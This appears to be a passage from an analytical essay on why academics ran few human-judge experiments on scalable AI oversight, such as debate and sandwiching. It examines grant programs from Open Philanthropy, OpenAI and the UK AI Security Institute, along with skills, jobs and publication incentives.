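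The first came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker where Cotra worked. She wrote in her 2021 essay that Open Philanthropy was unsure whether to prioritize this research and was not seeking applications. But later that year it asked for proposals on aligning deep learning systems. Beckstead and Bergal invited academics, companies and independent researchers to request up to $1 million over up to two years, and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models.

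One of the four research directions was better techniques for human feedback. Cotra, who wrote the description, especially wanted projects in which non-experts evaluate answers about law, medicine, programming or physics, so this direction was very well suited to university groups that wanted to try sandwiching. She also wanted to know how results change as people put more work into the feedback.

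Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $14.5 million in awards from April 2022, a total later updated to $15.7 million. The original list has 24 recipients, so the average award was about $600,000. At the crowdworker prices estimated earlier, an average award would pay for the judges in more than 20 studies able to detect a five-point improvement, though most academic grants go largely to salaries.

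Seven of the 24 recipients were in the human feedback category, and at least one of their grants led to human oversight experiments. Gabriel Recchia, whom Open Philanthropy lists without an institution, went on to run the two experiments on law, surgery and Lojban. The slower one cost more than $109,000 in participants' pay, so it probably wouldn't have happened without a grant. Another recipient, Samuel Bowman of New York University, co-authored the New York debate study, which began its pilots that fall, so the grant may have helped. But he also co-authored Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, which came out in the month of the awards, so his group had started this work before the money arrived.

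Chelsea Finn and David Krueger also received grants. Both had worked in 2016 on agents that see only some of their rewards, the version of scalable oversight that needs no human participants. Open Philanthropy lists Krueger's grant under truthful and honest AI and Finn's under "Other". These categories are too broad to show exactly what either did, but nothing indicates that they had been waiting for money to hire judges.

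In December 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt launched a second program, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, including $75,000 for computing and research costs. That $75,000 would have paid the judges for two studies of a five-point improvement, with about $20,000 left over. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

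OpenAI listed scalable oversight as one of its research directions, but defined it as using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. The application page described alignment as "a solvable machine learning problem", which would probably have appealed more to computer scientists than to psychologists. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which has a connection to the program, examined language models as substitutes for human judges on 20 language tasks. An OpenAI fellowship held by one author and European public funding for several others helped support this work.

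The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) puts the grant's acceptance rate below 2%, so even 20 awards would mean more than 1,000 applications. This suggests that money for alignment research in general was scarce, but most applicants may have wanted to pay for students and computing rather than participants.

The third program, the Alignment Project, is the most relevant because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that launched it, explicitly asked for human experiments. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Governments, companies and charities later raised the Alignment Project's fund to £27 million,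 including $7.5 million (£5.6 million) from OpenAI.

Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, was still looking for answers to the questions he and Askell had raised in 2019. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, one of the project's research agendas, recommends testing oversight protocols on people where language models can't yet carry them out. It asks researchers to:

- run small trials to find out how best to design such experiments
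- test whether cross-examination, the rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, helps as much as Barnes and Christiano thought
- try "prover-estimator debate", a protocol from 2025 meant to avoid some obfuscated arguments, with human participants
- find out whether small changes in what people see lead to very different outcomes

The first two items are basic work that OpenAI's team had begun by 2020. According to the agenda, more recent human experiments, such as the New York study, didn't use cross-examination. Nobody can copy a human debater, so even a well-funded group would have to design a substitute. In this case, the design problem that troubled Ought and OpenAI remained after money was no longer short.

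According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The three projects that AISI describes in its announcement do not involve human judges, though others may, since cognitive science is among the fields represented. One group is building an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses, another is applying the economics of incentives and information, and a third aims to make training results more predictable.

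UK AISI announced the awards on 20 February 2026 and promised another round that summer. In a notice on *The Alignment Project*, it now says a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Such unpredictable funding makes it risky for a university to build up a trained pool of judges and debaters. The long series of redesigns at Ought and OpenAI needed such a pool, though a single study doesn't.

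Some of the agenda's questions needed much less than these grants provide. AISI asked whether pooling judges' answers, weighting them by confidence or letting people talk beforehand would improve the results. Carro and colleagues tested all three in 2026 with online participants and fairly modest support.

The grants made a modest number of human experiments possible, including at least one that was clearly too expensive for an ordinary project. Most recipients wanted to study other things, which is hard to explain if many academics had oversight experiments ready and lacked only the money to pay participants. But grants awarded from 2022 onward can't show what academics would have done with the same money in 2017.

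### Between machine learning and psychology

Irving and Askell thought that running these experiments took more than training in machine learning. They said they couldn't specify all the experiments they needed without experience in other fields. The work requires understanding why an honest debater's victory means little if the liar is bad at lying. It also requires knowing how to recruit judges, divide them fairly between conditions and avoid giving away the answer, and few people learn both sets of skills in one degree.

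Design mistakes can waste the money spent on participants. For instance, Rahman and colleagues didn't randomly assign their judges to debate or consultancy, though random assignment is a routine precaution in experimental psychology.

But universities had people with much of the relevant experience. Researchers in human-computer interaction had long run "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine. The New York group had managed writers and crowdworkers for QuALITY before it studied debate. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), three computer scientists had more than 100 specialists in natural language processing write and review research ideas. An undergraduate intern and a faculty administrator helped with the review data and the finances. Gifts from Open Philanthropy and several companies, along with US government grants, supported the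 study, so a laboratory with money and administrative help could run this kind of experiment.

Jobs were also scarce. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that there were zero to two openings a year for people with the author's background. The author, a computational cognitive scientist, had run an experiment with thousands of participants and worked with computer scientists at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. OpenAI and Ought had been hiring when Irving and Askell's article appeared, but a few years later the author knew of only one position, at DeepMind. One applicant for it reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and programming, with no questions about research on people.

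Cotra, too, considered the small number of organizations offering such jobs a major bottleneck. She was less worried about specialist training. She described the work as engineering, managing contractors and common sense, and thought a good software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months. If she was right, more jobs would have produced more researchers fairly quickly. But a shortage of jobs doesn't explain why professors, who already had jobs and could choose their own subjects, didn't take up the work.

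One reason the cognitive scientist gives is that the experiments didn't sound enjoyable. The scientist had gone into psychology to understand people, and felt that imitating an AI experiment as closely as possible was "not really about understanding how humans work". Irving and Askell had described the same difference between the fields as an advantage. Most social scientists want findings that hold for people in everyday life, while an alignment researcher can train the judges and drop the bad ones. This makes a protocol easier to improve, but the results then apply to a small and unusual group of people, which a psychologist may find less interesting.

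This is one person's view, written for people who wanted careers in AI safety, and others might have been keener. Irving and Askell did suggest questions that seem well suited to psychology. They asked whether some people are exceptionally good at judging debates, as some amateurs are at forecasting world events, and whether the skill carries over between subjects. UK AISI makes a similar appeal, treating representative democracy as a case where less expert people have to supervise more expert ones.

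Publication incentives may have discouraged both groups, though the argument for this is mostly inference. Machine learning researchers usually get credit for a method that beats earlier methods on a shared test, and oversight research had no agreed test. A study with human judges also takes months, and its debaters may look dated if a better model comes out in that time. Editors of a psychology journal might care less about the model but want a more general finding about people. Irving and Askell argued that a negative result would be valuable because it would give researchers time to try something else, but it may seem less valuable to a PhD student who needs papers.

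However, Parrish and colleagues published two papers with their null results in the titles, and Recchia and colleagues also published null results. Nobody seems to have compared acceptance rates for human oversight studies and other safety papers, so the strength of this incentive is unknown.

Incentives may also affect which experiments researchers run now. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate mainly as a source of rewards for training, and only secondarily as a way to help people. Whether debate works for training is a sensible question, and a machine learning group can answer it without recruiting participants. As models improve, machine learning researchers can study more and more without learning to run experiments on people.

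### Which explanations the evidence can separate

For sandwiching, model access is clearly a separate obstacle from cost, because no group could have run the experiment before about 2020, however much money it had. Debates between people don't require a model, so model access can never have been an obstacle to them. That leaves cost, design, skills and interest as possible explanations.

Some funding was also available before good models were. The Future of Life Institute supported Krueger and colleagues, whose work needed no participants, and Open Philanthropy supported Ought, which ran many human experiments. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the recipients' interests mattered at least as much as the amount of money.

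The hardest period to interpret is the year or so when university experiments with human judges began. QuALITY appeared in late 2021, at almost the same time as OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone. Open Philanthropy made its awards in April 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. Bowman's group had experience with crowdworkers, its own dataset and a new grant, and Bowman had access to a private model through his work with Anthropic, so the group's productivity is consistent with every explanation. Recchia's experiments are a little more informative, because they used OpenAI's models and didn't depend on an answer key that someone else had built. They suggest that a grant, a public model and the ability to run a human study were enough by then, but they don't show which of the three had been missing before.

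Later funding makes the explanations harder to separate because the grants covered several needs. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for model access as well as research. The Alignment Project adds computing, model credits and advice from AISI researchers, and the advice might make up for a lack of experience. If these programs lead to more human experiments, nobody will be able to attribute the increase to money alone.

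The rejected applications would be better evidence. AISI turned down more than 700 proposals in its first round, and OpenAI probably turned down well over 1,000. If many of them asked for money to pay human judges, academics wanted to run these experiments and couldn't afford to. If hardly any did, even though AISI had published a list of human experiments it wanted, academics probably lacked the interest or skills. The funders could count the applications that asked for this money without revealing who had applied.
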